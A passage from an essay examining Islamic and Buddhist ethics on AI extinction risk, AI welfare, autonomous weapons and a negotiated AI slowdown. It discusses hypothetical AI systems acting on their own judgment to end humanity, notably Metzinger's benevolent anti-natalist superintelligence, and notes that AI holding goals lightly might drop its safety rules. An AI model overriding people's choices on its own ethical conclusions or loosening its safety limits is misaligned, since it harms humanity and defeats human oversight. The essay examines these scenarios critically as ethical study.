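AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the method to AI systems that answer religious questions. Such systems could help Muslims who live far from any scholar, but easier access is only an enhancement, whereas sound guidance is essential to religion. Asking machines might also erode the practice of learning from scholars. They would therefore let scholars use AI to search texts but not let AI issue fatwas by itself. They also warn that non-specialists shouldn't draw conclusions from the method on their own. The verdicts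 on the six measures below are inferences, and a qualified jurist might reject them.

### Why extinction would be wrong

A machine that killed everyone would destroy all five protected interests at once, because religion, intellect, lineage and property all depend on living people. Extinction would therefore be among the worst harms in Islamic law. This reasoning doesn't establish whether anything would be lost beyond the lives of the people killed.

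Muslims often quote Qur'an 5:32 on the value of life. In it, God tells the children of Israel that killing one person, except as punishment for murder or for spreading corruption in the land, is like killing all of humanity, and that saving one person is like saving everyone. The verse is meant to raise the value of one life, not to lower the value of the rest, so hardly anyone reads it as saying that killing eight billion people is no worse than killing one. An equivalence theorist could still accept this reading, because the verse is about killing and saving people who already exist.

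Jurists have used the interest in lineage mainly to defend rules about marriage and parenthood. Applying it to the whole species is a modern inference, but a small step, because no lineage survives if nobody has children. Islamic law doesn't oblige each Muslim to become a parent, but it does recognise communal obligations, such as burying the dead. Everyone is at fault if nobody fulfils such an obligation, but once enough people do, the rest are excused. Keeping humanity going fits this pattern well, so even a gentle, voluntary extinction would be a collective sin. Early Muslims also made sacrifices for people not yet born. Umar, the second caliph, refused to divide conquered farmland among his soldiers because later generations would have had no share in it.

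The idea of stewardship implies that humanity does not belong to the people now alive. In Qur'an 33:72, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it, and human beings take it on. In 2:30, he tells the angels that he will place a steward on earth. They ask why he would choose a creature that spreads corruption and sheds blood, and he replies that he knows what they do not. Some pro-extinctionists ask a similar question today. Some commentators think that the Arabic word *khalifa* here means a successor to earlier creatures rather than God's deputy, but the verse about the trust supports the idea of stewardship either way. In *Averting the Existential Threat of the Planet*, Shaleh and Islam derive from Islamic ethics a collective duty to avert environmental collapse, and the same reasoning should cover a danger that people build themselves.

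When companions of Muhammad asked him about withdrawal as contraception, he answered that every soul God means to create will come into being. On a strict reading, extinction couldn't deprive trillions of future people of their lives, because God never intended to create them. The wrong would lie in betraying the trust, and, as in Riedener's Thomism, it would be about equally grave however long humanity might otherwise have lasted. This differs somewhat from the further-loss view that utilitarians hold.

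Communal obligation also helps settle whether a farmer in Peru shares the duty to prevent extinction, which Riedener's argument left unclear. If the duty is communal, she is responsible for it until enough people have done enough to fulfil it. The work falls on those with the skill or power to do it, and she may only need to support them.

### If God has fixed the Hour

Muslims believe that the world will end at the Hour, after which God will raise the dead and judge everyone. In Qur'an 7:187, God says that only he knows when it will come. If he has fixed the date, trying to prevent extinction might seem pointless. Belief in providence raises the same objection for Christians.

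If the objection held, it would also count against preventing individual deaths. Muslims also believe that God has fixed the time of each person's death, yet Islamic law forbids murder and encourages medicine. When Umar was travelling to Syria and heard of a plague there, he turned back. One of his commanders asked whether he was fleeing from God's decree, and Umar said yes, to God's decree. On his view, what people do to protect themselves is also part of God's decree, so the decree gives them no reason to do less.

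In the best-known text on the subject, Muhammad says that anyone holding a sapling when the Hour comes should plant it if there is time. The text appears in *Attending to this world*, a chapter of a collection by the ninth-century scholar al-Bukhari. HadithWeb's *Musnad Ahmad ibn Hanbal 12981* gives another version of this hadith (a report of Muhammad's words or deeds) and grades it as sound. IslamOnline's *The Prophet of Mercy* points out that Muhammad tells the person to plant, not to repent or pray.

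In the hadith, Muhammad tells people to plant the tree even though it will never bear fruit, which rules out fatalism as an excuse for doing nothing. A total utilitarian would see no reason to plant it. Planting the tree doesn't delay the Hour, so the hadith is no evidence that people could prevent the end of the world. It also doesn't help anyone choose between a useful treaty and a useless one.

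A companion report in the same chapter fits AI better. Abdullah ibn Salam, an early follower of Muhammad, tells a man who is planting palm trees to carry on even if he hears that the Dajjal has appeared, because people will still need a livelihood afterwards. The Dajjal is a deceiver whom Muslims expect near the end of time. The report has less authority because the words are not Muhammad's, but its warning applies to superintelligence. People could easily mistake a terrifying event for the end of the world and give up when there would still be others to look after.

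Muslim tradition also describes events that must happen before the Hour, including the return of Jesus. If taken literally, these prophecies, like the Christian promises, rule out human extinction before then, but not the deaths of billions of people.

### What Muslim authorities have said about AI

The broadest ruling is from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists that serves the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (*fiqh* means jurisprudence). The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adopted in Doha in May of that year, makes AI permissible by default under six conditions:

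- Its purpose, funding and results must be lawful.
- It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult religions.
- It must protect information, rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten individual, social or national security.
- Its users must be honest and transparent.

A system with a real chance of killing everyone would fail the second and fifth conditions, although the jurists don't mention extinction. The resolution is therefore stricter than "permissible by default" suggests. The Academy had also reviewed an ethical code for AI that 53 countries approved in March 2025, according to ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

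Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar in Cairo, Sunni Islam's most prestigious centre of learning, has come closer to the subject. The Muslim Council of Elders' *The Grand Imam unveils a forthcoming global document on AI ethics* (2025) reports that in May 2025 he warned that AI without safeguards could threaten humanity itself. He and Pope Francis had started a joint document on AI ethics but had not finished it when Francis died. In June 2026 al-Tayeb told the UN's deputy secretary-general that the question is who will regulate AI, by what values, and who will answer for it. According to the Muslim Council of Elders (2026), he also feared that a few people might control the technology and with it the fate of nations. But his examples of harm are weaker critical thinking, stolen work and declining respect for human dignity. He worries about people who use AI without ethics and doesn't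 describe a superintelligence with its own goals.

Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, has dealt mostly with everyday uses. Its 2025 conference was about training muftis for the age of AI, as its *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* records. In January 2026 it ruled that Muslims may not rely on tools such as ChatGPT to interpret the Qur'an, according to Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). In Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, however, the Grand Mufti looks forward to using AI in issuing fatwas.

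### Where Muslim scholars of AI disagree

The philosopher Amana Raquib starts from virtue. The five interests define what technology is for, and developers and users need the character to use it that way. On this approach, fewer crashes are not enough to justify self-driving cars, because driving also teaches responsibility and empathy. This is hard to accept if the cars would save many lives, since life is one of the five interests. But the approach raises the question of why anyone needs a superintelligence at all, which risk estimates leave out.

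Elmahjub (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, argues for a pluralist standard for AI that doesn't rest on Western ethics alone. He also finds pluralism within Islam, whose jurisprudence can support building AI infrastructure because this would produce the most benefit, but can also support refusing to judge AI by its benefits alone. If he is right, two competent jurists could agree on every fact about an AI slowdown and still reach opposite verdicts. Ghaly (2023), in *What Makes Work “Good” in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, thinks that Muslims have to revisit their moral concepts before they can judge AI in the workplace, which suggests that existing maxims may not provide ready-made answers.

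Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, objects to the assumption that AI is inevitable. He compares its developers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look like living snakes to keep a tyrant in power. He also compares AI to the golden calf, which the people of Moses made by melting down their valuables and worshipped because it seemed to make a lowing sound. He thinks AI companies are now melting down human writing and art to make another idol. He argues that in a good future, individuals and whole societies can refuse AI without being worse off.

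AbuTaleb and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think Muslims can't realistically stay out of AI and should build their own models and computing centres to avoid depending on a few American firms. Chaudhary could reply that AI built by Muslims would still be a golden calf. But a country that depends on foreign AI for its hospitals and schools isn't in a good position to refuse anything, so exercising Chaudhary's right to say no may require some of the infrastructure that AbuTaleb and colleagues want.

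### Dignity, spirit and responsibility

In Qur'an 17:70, God says that he has honoured the children of Adam and preferred them to much of what he created. He honours them as Adam's children, so their dignity, as in Catholic teaching, doesn't depend on their abilities. Because the verse says "much of", many commentators infer that some creatures, such as angels, may rank as high as people or higher. A Muslim would therefore find it harder than Pope Leo does to argue that nothing may ever surpass humanity. The verse better supports objections to machines that rule or humiliate people.

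Most jurists would deny that a machine could have a spirit, because only God gives one. In the Qur'an, he breathes his spirit into Adam. In verse 17:85, when people ask Muhammad about the spirit, God tells him to answer that it is God's affair and that they know very little. That answer makes it hard to claim that engineers could create a spirit, but also hard to prove that no machine will ever have one. In the story that Chaudhary uses, God turns Moses's wooden staff into a real serpent, so a Muslim can't say that lifeless matter could never come alive. Jurists would probably appeal to the maxim that doubt does not overturn certainty, and continue to treat computers as tools until someone shows otherwise.

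Legal responsibility belongs to a *mukallaf*, someone with enough understanding and freedom to answer to God and the courts. AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that AI lacks sentience, will and moral agency, so only people can be liable for what it does. But Muslims believe that jinn, unseen beings made of fire, also answer to God, so a machine would be excluded for lacking will or understanding, not simply for being nonhuman.

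The International Islamic Fiqh Academy has left open whether the law should grant AI legal personality, and recommended a study of the question. Legal personality needn't imply that a machine has a mind, since many modern jurists accept that a company can own property and owe debts, and cite charitable endowments as an older example. The study might therefore conclude that people should be able to sue AI systems even if those systems have no inner life.

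In Islamic ethics, a being can have moral standing without being morally responsible. Muhammad said that a woman went to hell for confining a cat until it starved, though cats bear no moral responsibility. If an AI system could suffer, it would have moral standing similar to that of animals. But an AI successor could hardly inherit humanity's trust unless it could also answer to God, so most jurists would regard a world of machines as one in which the human trust had failed.

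### The negotiated slowdown, step by step

The agreement in the earlier example cuts the risk of extinction this century from 20% to 18% but delays cures that would have saved 200 million people.

No text forbids such a treaty, and in Qur'an 5:1 God commands believers to keep their agreements. But because AI is permissible by default, anyone who wants to restrict it needs a good reason. Safeguarding the protected interests is one such reason, since extinction would destroy all of them. Those interests can also weigh against a restriction, because it could delay a cure that someone needs to survive.

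A jurist then has to decide whether the delayed cures are a harm or a lost benefit. If they are a lost benefit, because the treaty wouldn't give anyone a disease, preventing harm takes precedence and the jurist favors the slowdown. If the 200 million deaths are a harm that the treaty causes, the jurist has to choose the lesser of two harms. The equivalence theorist counted only the expected deaths of people now alive, and on that count the slowdown is the greater harm, with 200 million deaths against 160 million. The jurist would also count lineage and religion, which the diseases would leave intact and extinction would not, and would give a harm to everyone more weight than a harm to some.

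The hardest step concerns certainty. AbuTaleb and colleagues rank definite harms above speculative benefits, and in this example the deaths from disease are definite while extinction is only possible. Blocking the means also depends on how likely the harm is. Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century jurist from Granada, graded actions by how often they lead to harm. He forbade digging a well just behind a door, where people are practically certain to fall into it in the dark, but allowed digging one where people seldom fall in. Malik and al-Shafi'i, who each founded one of the four Sunni schools of law, disagreed about actions that lead to harm often but not usually. Malik would block them, while al-Shafi'i generally would not. A 20% risk seems to belong in this disputed class. A risk of one in a thousand would count as rare, and a jurist who looked only at frequency might allow it even if the harm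 were the death of everyone.

Riedener's example of stones thrown off a cliff shows why that can't be right. The method also takes severity into account. Umar, for example, turned back from a plague he might not have caught. AbuTaleb and colleagues write that "Where harm is credible and far-reaching, restraint is a necessity", and extinction is as far-reaching as a harm can be. Jurists have a duty to learn the facts from people who know them, so they should ask AI researchers whether the danger is credible. But Islamic law has no agreed way to multiply a small change in probability by an enormous loss, so a jurist could accept the danger as real and still think that two percentage points are too few to justify the delay.

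The treaty could do harm too. If the United States and China wrote it, it might leave Muslim countries permanently dependent on foreign systems. It might also restrict far more than it needs to, and jurists hold that an exception made out of necessity should go no further than the necessity requires.

This reasoning supports the treaty, with conditions. A jurist would probably want it to spare medical AI as far as possible, give other countries a say, and lapse if the danger passes. Most of the cures it would otherwise delay might then arrive on time, which would weaken the main argument against the treaty. If researchers showed that the risk was negligible, AI would again be permissible by default and the case for slowing down would mostly disappear. Chaudhary's case would remain, because he wants societies to be free to refuse even harmless AI and is already sceptical of claims about superintelligence.

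### The other five measures

Outside audits with liability get the clearest approval. Muhammad said that someone who practises medicine without being known as a physician is liable for the harm they cause, and AbuTaleb and colleagues put AI developers in a similar position. They reject comparing developers to a dog owner or the parent of a small child, because developers can build limits into a system. If developers release it anyway, they are answerable for harm they could have foreseen. Medieval Muslim cities also had a market inspector who checked weights, food and sometimes doctors, a fairly close precedent for an outside auditor.

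Islamic ethics also supports the ban on lethal decisions by machines, though by inference. Islamic law allows killing only for a lawful reason, and someone has to judge that the reason applies to the particular person. A machine with no understanding can't make that judgment. The common objection that nobody would be responsible for the machine's mistakes is weaker here, since jurists would always trace the death to a human. But in Qur'an 8:60, God tells believers to prepare what force they can against their enemies, so some Muslim governments might refuse to give up these weapons unless their rivals did the same.

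Islamic ethics supports alignment research, but that support depends on whose values the systems learn. Making systems safer protects life, and it could even be a communal obligation for those able to do it. However, AbuTaleb and colleagues note that developers train their models mostly on English and Western material, and they fear this will gradually shift religious teaching towards secular assumptions. A perfectly obedient AI with the wrong values would threaten religion, the first of the five interests.

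Islamic ethics comes closest to having no position on AI welfare protections. If machines feel nothing, nobody owes them protection, but protecting them is still permissible, so a company may let its model end an abusive conversation. A jurist would object if the rules led to human deaths or encouraged people to revere machines, which is Chaudhary's worry about the golden calf. If an AI system were proven able to suffer, Islamic ethics would support protecting it, because the duty not to torment animals would clearly extend to it.

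Al-Tayeb fears control by a few, and a single secured project run by one state would concentrate control more than the present race between companies does. Most Muslims would also be living under a power they had no part in choosing. But Sunni thought has long feared civil war more than bad government, which gives an argument for the project. Ibn Taymiyya, a jurist who died in 1328, quoted a saying that sixty years under an unjust ruler are better than one night without a ruler. If the only alternative were a race that would probably kill everyone, the lesser-harm maxim could lead a jurist to accept the project, but that justification would no longer hold if a workable treaty were available.

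## Buddhist ethics: suffering, rebirth and conscious machines

Catholics and Muslims can explain why humanity should survive by saying that God gave people a nature to fulfil or a trust to keep. Buddhists don't believe in such a creator. Hardly any of them welcome human extinction, even though they teach that ordinary life contains more suffering than satisfaction. Their main reason is factual rather than moral, since they think that people who die are born again somewhere else.

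Buddhism has several hundred million followers and no central authority. Its two main living branches are Theravada, which is strongest in Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, and Mahayana, which is strongest in East Asia and Tibet. Its classical texts are more than a thousand years old, so the verdicts on the six measures are again inferences.

### Suffering and its causes

The central problem in Buddhism is *duhkha*, a Sanskrit word usually translated as suffering. It covers agony, but also the unease of someone who has everything they want and knows it won't last. Buddhists trace it to craving and aversion, and trace these in turn to people's mistaken experience of themselves as lasting selves who own their thoughts and direct their actions. Buddhists hold that there is no such self, only a causal series of physical and mental events. It takes long practice in meditation and morality, not just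 agreement with this doctrine, to stop seeing the world from the standpoint of a self. Someone who does so has awakened, and is free from both suffering and rebirth.

Everyone else is born again and again, as a human, an animal, a god or an inhabitant of hell, depending on the moral quality of their actions. The Mahayana ideal is the bodhisattva, who vows to awaken for the sake of all sentient beings and keeps taking new births to help them. Committed lay Buddhists follow five precepts, the first of which forbids killing.

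### Why extinction would not end suffering

The argument for welcoming human extinction is that, if life is mostly suffering, extinction would end a great deal of suffering.

In *Buddhism and effective altruism*, the philosopher Calvin Baker (2022) asks what Indian Buddhist thinkers of the first eight centuries CE would make of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and puts some of them into preventing extinction. He argues that most of its projects are futile in the long run. A bed net may save a child from malaria, which is good, but the child will eventually die, be reborn and suffer again. Only awakening ends this cycle. Extinction would not end it, because everyone who died would be reborn elsewhere with their craving and delusion intact.

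Besides achieving nothing, extinction would be bad because human life is an unusually good opportunity to practise. In one of the Buddha's similes, a blind turtle surfaces in a vast ocean once every hundred years, while a yoke with a single hole drifts on the water. The turtle will put its neck through the hole sooner than a being who has fallen into the lower realms will become human again. Animals can't follow the teaching, and gods are usually too comfortable to feel they need it. If humanity died out, nobody could be born human on Earth, and beings would probably wait even longer for their chance to practise. Baker thinks Buddhists might therefore support efforts to reduce existential risk, to preserve good conditions for awakening rather than to prolong life for its own sake.

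Killing everyone would also break the first precept on an enormous scale. The monastic code deals with the idea that death is a release. It tells of monks who meditated on the foulness of the body until disgust made them want to die, and of a man named Migalandika who killed many of them. When he felt remorse, a spirit serving Mara, the tempter, assured him that he was doing good by carrying across those who had not yet crossed. The Buddha then ruled that a monk who kills a human being must leave the order, and later extended the rule to monks who persuade someone to die by praising death. A machine that killed people to spare them suffering would repeat Migalandika's mistake.

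Some Mahayana texts allow exceptions. In a famous story, a bodhisattva who captains a ship kills a robber, both to save five hundred passengers and to spare the robber the hell he would have earned by murdering them. Baker accepts that bodhisattvas may be an exception in special cases, since they have the wisdom to foresee the consequences, but he doesn't think this extends to ordinary people who believe they have predicted the consequences correctly. A superintelligence might claim to have a bodhisattva's foresight, but the captain's reasoning still wouldn't justify killing everyone, because doing so wouldn't free anyone.

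In the earlier story, a machine persuades everyone by honest argument to stop having children. Nobody kills anyone, so the precept against killing doesn't apply. Traditional Buddhists don't object to childlessness as such, since their monks and nuns are celibate. But they would still regret the outcome, for the sake of the beings who might have been born human.

It is less clear how much they would give up to prevent it. Baker suspects that a donor would usually do more good, by Buddhist standards, by supporting monasteries and teachers. He also describes a Buddhist distrust of complicated plans to help others when the people making them have not yet dealt with their own self-centredness. One of his examples is the argument that AI is among the most likely causes of human extinction this century. That argument looked more speculative in 2022 than it does now that the biggest AI labs have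 endorsed a slower pace.

A Buddhist would also not be moved by the trillions of future lives that matter so much to a total utilitarian. Ord imagines humanity spreading through the universe and flourishing there for as long as possible. Baker says a Buddhist would see this as craving for existence on a cosmic scale. A spacefaring Buddhist civilisation would be far smaller. It would travel only to help aliens, and if it learned that there were none within reach, its members would awaken and leave the cycle of rebirth as quickly as they could. Humanity would then be gone, which no traditional Buddhist would call a catastrophe.

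### Decline and renewal

The traditional picture also makes extinction less final than it is for Riedener or the utilitarians. The *Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta*, a discourse in the Theravada canon, describes a line of kings who rule the whole earth justly and without violence. Then one of them neglects to provide for the poor. Poverty leads to theft, and when the king starts executing thieves, the thieves arm themselves and begin to kill. As people grow more violent and dishonest, their lifespan falls over many generations from 80,000 years to ten. Finally, for seven days, people see one another as wild beasts and slaughter each other with swords.

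A few people hide in forests, caves and hollow trees because they want neither to kill nor to be killed. When they come out, they are overjoyed to find others alive, and they resolve to stop killing. Their children live for twenty years, their grandchildren for forty, and eventually people live for 80,000 years again. Metteyya, the next Buddha, then appears and teaches.

In this story humanity nearly dies out, and its recovery depends on the survivors. In the next discourse in the canon, when a world ends, most of its beings are reborn as shining creatures in a heaven. When a new world forms, they drift down to it and slowly become human. So even if nobody survived, there would eventually be people again. A traditional Buddhist can agree with Parfit that killing everyone would be far worse than killing nearly everyone, because the wait for the next human births would be immensely longer.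 But they can't agree that it would end humanity's future permanently.

Nothing in the discourse suggests that the decline is fated. It starts with a bad policy and ends when people decide to behave differently, and the suffering in the meantime is real. The belief that everything will come round again therefore doesn't remove the need to prevent a catastrophe.

### If nobody is reborn

Many contemporary Buddhists doubt or reject rebirth. Without rebirth, death would end a person's suffering, so the main reply to the argument for extinction fails.

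In *Buddhism and Utilitarianism*, Baker argues that the implications of this problem depend on how pessimistic Buddhism is. A strong pessimist thinks that suffering is bad and its absence merely neutral, so nothing is positively good. Jan Westerhoff has pointed out that if this is true and there is no rebirth, death would achieve the goal of the Buddhist path faster than practice does. The best thing anyone could do would then be to destroy all sentient life. Baker regards that implication as a decisive reason to reject strong pessimism. A weak pessimist thinks there are real goods but that suffering currently outweighs them, and can hope that this will change.

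Baker thinks weak pessimism is the better reading of the texts. The Buddha denied that awakened people simply cease to exist when their bodies die, and early texts call nirvana the greatest bliss. Shantideva, an eighth-century monk who is the most important source for Mahayana ethics, wished that all beings would live happily forever. Baker also finds strong pessimism hard to believe, because it implies that even the best experience of someone's life would have been better left out.

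Secular Buddhists who think death is the end can't use all of this evidence, because they can't appeal to what happens to the awakened after they die. The bliss of nirvana is more useful to them, because people are supposed to attain it while alive. Baker suggests that conscious freedom from suffering is positively good, which would make a world of awakened beings better than an empty world, which would be neither good nor bad. If so, extinction would mean losing that good.

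Baker doubts that Buddhists would want to create new beings just so that those beings could overcome suffering, since Buddhist ethics aims to solve the problem of suffering for those who have it. A secular Buddhist would therefore condemn a machine that killed everyone but, much like an equivalence theorist, would have little objection to a gentle, voluntary extinction. A traditional Buddhist, who shares the same moral teaching and differs only in believing that beings are waiting to be born, would regret both.

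### A machine that decides nobody should be born

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that agrees with the pessimists. It understands ethics better than people do and fully respects their interests and values. It discovers that animals and humans almost never have even as much good experience as bad, and that evolution has kept them from noticing this. It also notices that suffering is not simply the opposite of joy, because suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. It infers that people care even more about minimising suffering than about maximising happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth, and it "decides to act benevolently".

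Metzinger doesn't predict that this will happen. He also notes that anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, generally don't want to kill anyone. His machine might just explain its findings gently and ask people to stop having children. He thinks most would refuse, however good its arguments, because of what he calls existence bias, a tendency to do almost anything to stay alive. He credits the Buddha with recognising this 2,500 years ago as the craving for existence.

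But in the same teaching, the Buddha also named the craving for non-existence as a cause of suffering. A Buddhist can therefore accept Metzinger's diagnosis of human bias without accepting the machine's conclusion. If rebirth is real, that conclusion also rests on a factual mistake. Nobody suffers from not existing, but having no children wouldn't bring non-existence about, because the beings who would have been born here would be born elsewhere.

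A secular Buddhist has to answer differently, and much of that answer comes from Metzinger himself. He admits that his premise about the balance of experience may be false, or that people could make it false through meditation, drugs or changes to the brain. The superintelligence might guide them to a life without a sense of self. His remaining worry is wild animals, who would go on suffering even if every human became a "vegan Buddha". That worry is serious for anyone who cares about all sentient beings, but it hardly favours human extinction, because wild animals would still suffer and nobody would be left who might help them.

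The story is awkward for alignment research because Metzinger stipulates that the machine has no alignment problem. It acts on human values and works out what follows from them better than people can. Anyone who finds the result appalling must believe either that the machine is wrong about the facts or that an AI needs limits besides faithfulness to human values.

### No self, but perhaps no feeling either

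In the Buddhist view, people have no soul or lasting self, so Buddhists can't use the Catholic argument that a machine can't bear God's image because it has no soul. If a stream of mental events is enough for moral standing, it shouldn't matter whether the stream depends on neurons or silicon.

This removes one barrier, but it doesn't show that any machine feels anything. A stone has no self either, and nobody worries about its welfare. For a Buddhist, a person differs from a stone by being conscious, and a Buddhist can think that computers, like stones, are not conscious. Chris Scammell's *Emptiness and Emerging AI* describes a 2025 London symposium where some participants held this view. Jan van der Breggen said that AI lacks the "knowing and clear" mind that people have. Lily Ng said that it has no experience because it consists of patterns and statistical predictions. Both accepted that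 people may be just as empty of a fixed self as AI systems are.

The Dalai Lama was more open to the idea when scientists asked him about it in 1987, in conversations published as *Gentle Bridges*. He said it was hard to rule out that a computer could be a living being. In his view, consciousness doesn't arise from matter, so engineers could never manufacture it. But if they built something physically suitable, an existing stream of consciousness might enter it, as one enters an embryo at conception. He joked that a scientist who had spent his life with computers might be reborn in one, and said people would have to wait and see. Traditional Buddhists already believe that some beings are born without parents, so birth in a machine, though strange, would not be absurd.

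If that is right, a machine's intelligence is little guide to whether it is conscious, and a simple computer might be conscious when a brilliant one is not. The view also leaves open whether an AI successor to humanity would be a loss. Baker notes that Buddhists reject the idea of a sacred human essence, so they have no reason to insist that only humans can practise the path. Machines without consciousness would preserve nothing that makes human birth precious, but machines that could suffer, understand the teaching and awaken might preserve all of it.

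Other Buddhist thinkers are more interested in what AI is for. Somparn Promta and Kenneth Himma argued in 2008 that creating artificial intelligence could be good only as a means to an end. Soraj Hongladarom, a Thai philosopher, would judge AI by whether it reduces suffering for everyone, and thinks a truly excellent machine must be ethically as well as technically excellent. Peter Hershock worries more about machines that serve people too well than about machines that disobey them. Systems that learn what people want and keep supplying it also train people to go on wanting, a habit the Buddhist path is supposed to undo.

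### Building machines that care

Some researchers hope to make AI safer by building Buddhist ideas into it. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) defines stress as the gap between a system's present state and its best state, care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the ability to find ways of doing so. It compares minds by how far their care reaches. A bacterium cares about the sugar around it, a dog probably can't care about something a hundred miles away in two months' time, and people care about events after their own deaths. The paper proposes the bodhisattva's vow as a design principle for advanced AI. The vow covers all beings everywhere and for ever, so a system that adopted it would always have more to learn.

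However, the reach of a goal has little to do with kindness. A machine that wanted to turn every galaxy into computer chips would also have a very large goal. Doctor and colleagues discuss a similar case, Mara's wish to prevent every being from awakening. They reply that Mara only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less intelligence than transforming them. This isn't convincing, because Mara could only keep every being from awakening for ever by understanding everything that might awaken them.

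Laukkonen and colleagues make a more concrete proposal in *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They want AI systems to have four qualities:

- Mindfulness, so that a system monitors itself and notices when it has picked up a new subgoal.
- Emptiness, so that it treats no belief or goal as absolute.
- Non-duality, so that it doesn't see itself as fundamentally separate from others.
- Boundless care, so that it tries to reduce the suffering of all beings.

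Developers could build these qualities into a system's architecture or reward them in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They could also write a charter of contemplative values, train the model to criticise and revise its own answers against it, and use a separate program to block answers that violate it.

The published evidence so far concerns only prompts. Laukkonen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 prompts from AILuminate, a test of how models respond to harmful requests. They compared the unmodified prompts with six versions that added contemplative instructions. Another language model graded the answers on seven criteria, and most of the modified versions scored significantly better. The reported effect size was 0.96, or nearly one standard deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate,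 the effect on cooperation was more than seven standard deviations.

These results are weaker than they look. The comparison was with no added instruction, so they can't show whether Buddhist ideas work better than a plain request to be careful or the parable of the Good Samaritan. An effect of seven standard deviations is almost unheard of in studies of people. Here it probably means that a model told to see no boundary between itself and others treats this as an instruction to cooperate. Neither test shows what a far more capable system would do if its goals conflicted with human survival. Laukkonen and colleagues call the experiments a pilot. They warn that a model might follow a charter only superficially, and that companies might call a product compassionate just to sell it.

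The four qualities also carry risks, since a system that holds every goal lightly may hold its safety rules lightly too. Nagarjuna, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea of emptiness, warned that misunderstanding it is like picking up a snake the wrong way. Metzinger's machine also started from boundless care for the suffering of all beings. In traditional Buddhism, compassion comes with a precept against killing. None of the four qualities is a rule of that kind, so developers who draw on Buddhist compassion would be wise to include the precept.

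### Stress-testing a million copies

AI welfare protections are a harder case for Buddhists than for Catholics, who mostly think there is nobody to protect. Suppose a company plans a stress test on a million copies of a model, and its researchers put the chance that the copies can suffer at one in a thousand (both numbers are invented). The test would torment every copy if they can suffer, but harm no one if they feel nothing.

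Buddhist ethics is concerned with every sentient being, so a conscious machine could matter morally. Doctor and colleagues conclude from this that duties to new kinds of beings can't depend on what they are made of or whether somebody designed them.

Baker explains that, for Buddhists, pain is bad only to the extent that a being is averse to it. A runner, for example, may enjoy the burning in her legs. So a model that merely registers damage wouldn't suffer, while a model with no sense of pain might, if it desperately wanted its situation to be different. Metzinger similarly thinks that only a conscious system that identifies with its unpleasant experience can suffer. Inspectors should therefore look for signs of aversion and of a sense of self, as well as reports of pain. A model that has learned from human writing can describe suffering without feeling anything, so the chance of one in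 a thousand may stay very uncertain.

Buddhist texts offer two ways to deal with that uncertainty. Shantideva wanted to dispel suffering no matter whose it is. His approach seems to lead naturally to multiplying the number of beings by the probability that they suffer, which gives an expected total of a thousand tormented beings for the test. Theravada commentators pay more attention to the state of mind of the person who acts. In their view, someone breaks the precept against killing only if they know their victim is alive, so an engineer who sincerely believes that a model is lifeless does nothing wrong by deleting it. But someone who suspects that a million beings may be in torment and doesn't care is already cultivating indifference. Buddhist monks traditionally carry a strainer for their drinking water, a small precaution that lets them keep drinking while avoiding harm to tiny creatures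 they may never see.

The company should do something similar. If testing a hundred copies would reveal as much as testing a million, using the smaller number reduces the expected number of victims from 1,000 to 0.1. If the test might uncover a flaw that could kill people, Shantideva's principle of accepting a small suffering to prevent a greater one would allow the test at that scale. Letting models end abusive conversations is even easier to justify, since Buddhists can share the Catholic concern for the user's character.

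Metzinger goes much further and wants a moratorium on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or risks doing so, because copying conscious systems could vastly increase suffering in the universe. This argument is strongest for secular Buddhists, who would regard every conscious machine as a new victim. On the Dalai Lama's view, engineers give existing beings another place to be born rather than creating new ones, though this would still be terrible if that place were a kind of hell.

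The best Buddhist objection comes from Thupten Jinpa, the Dalai Lama's main English interpreter for many years. According to Scammell, he has warned that people "should never cross the line of attributing sentience to a machine", because doing so may make human sentience seem less important, and people who dehumanise others are capable of horrors. But a dangerous belief can still be true, and if machines did suffer, ignoring their suffering would be a horror too. His warning is a good reason to word the rules as precautions, without declaring that any system is conscious.

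Buddhists should also be wary of rules that forbid developers to shut systems down. If an AI system were sentient, permanently deleting it might count as killing, but pausing it and keeping a copy probably would not. Buddhist ethics supports the protections, provided they do not rest on claims beyond what anyone knows and they leave people able to stop a dangerous machine.

### Weapons, treaties and power

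The lethal-decision ban gets the firmest approval, because of the first precept, against killing, and because the Buddha told lay followers not to trade in weapons. Theravada commentators hold that a person can kill by giving an order or setting a trap. An autonomous weapon is a sophisticated trap, so they would reject the argument that it spares soldiers the bad karma of killing. But the precept applies to human soldiers too, so it doesn't explain why a machine's decision to kill would be worse than a person's. Buddhist states have also fought many wars. In a Sri Lankan chronicle, monks comfort a victorious king by telling him that only one and a half of the enemies he killed counted as human beings.

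A Buddhist would approve of alignment research conditionally. Preventing machines from killing people is plainly good, but Hershock's worry applies to any system aligned with whatever people happen to want, and a Buddhist would prefer a system that helped people to want less.

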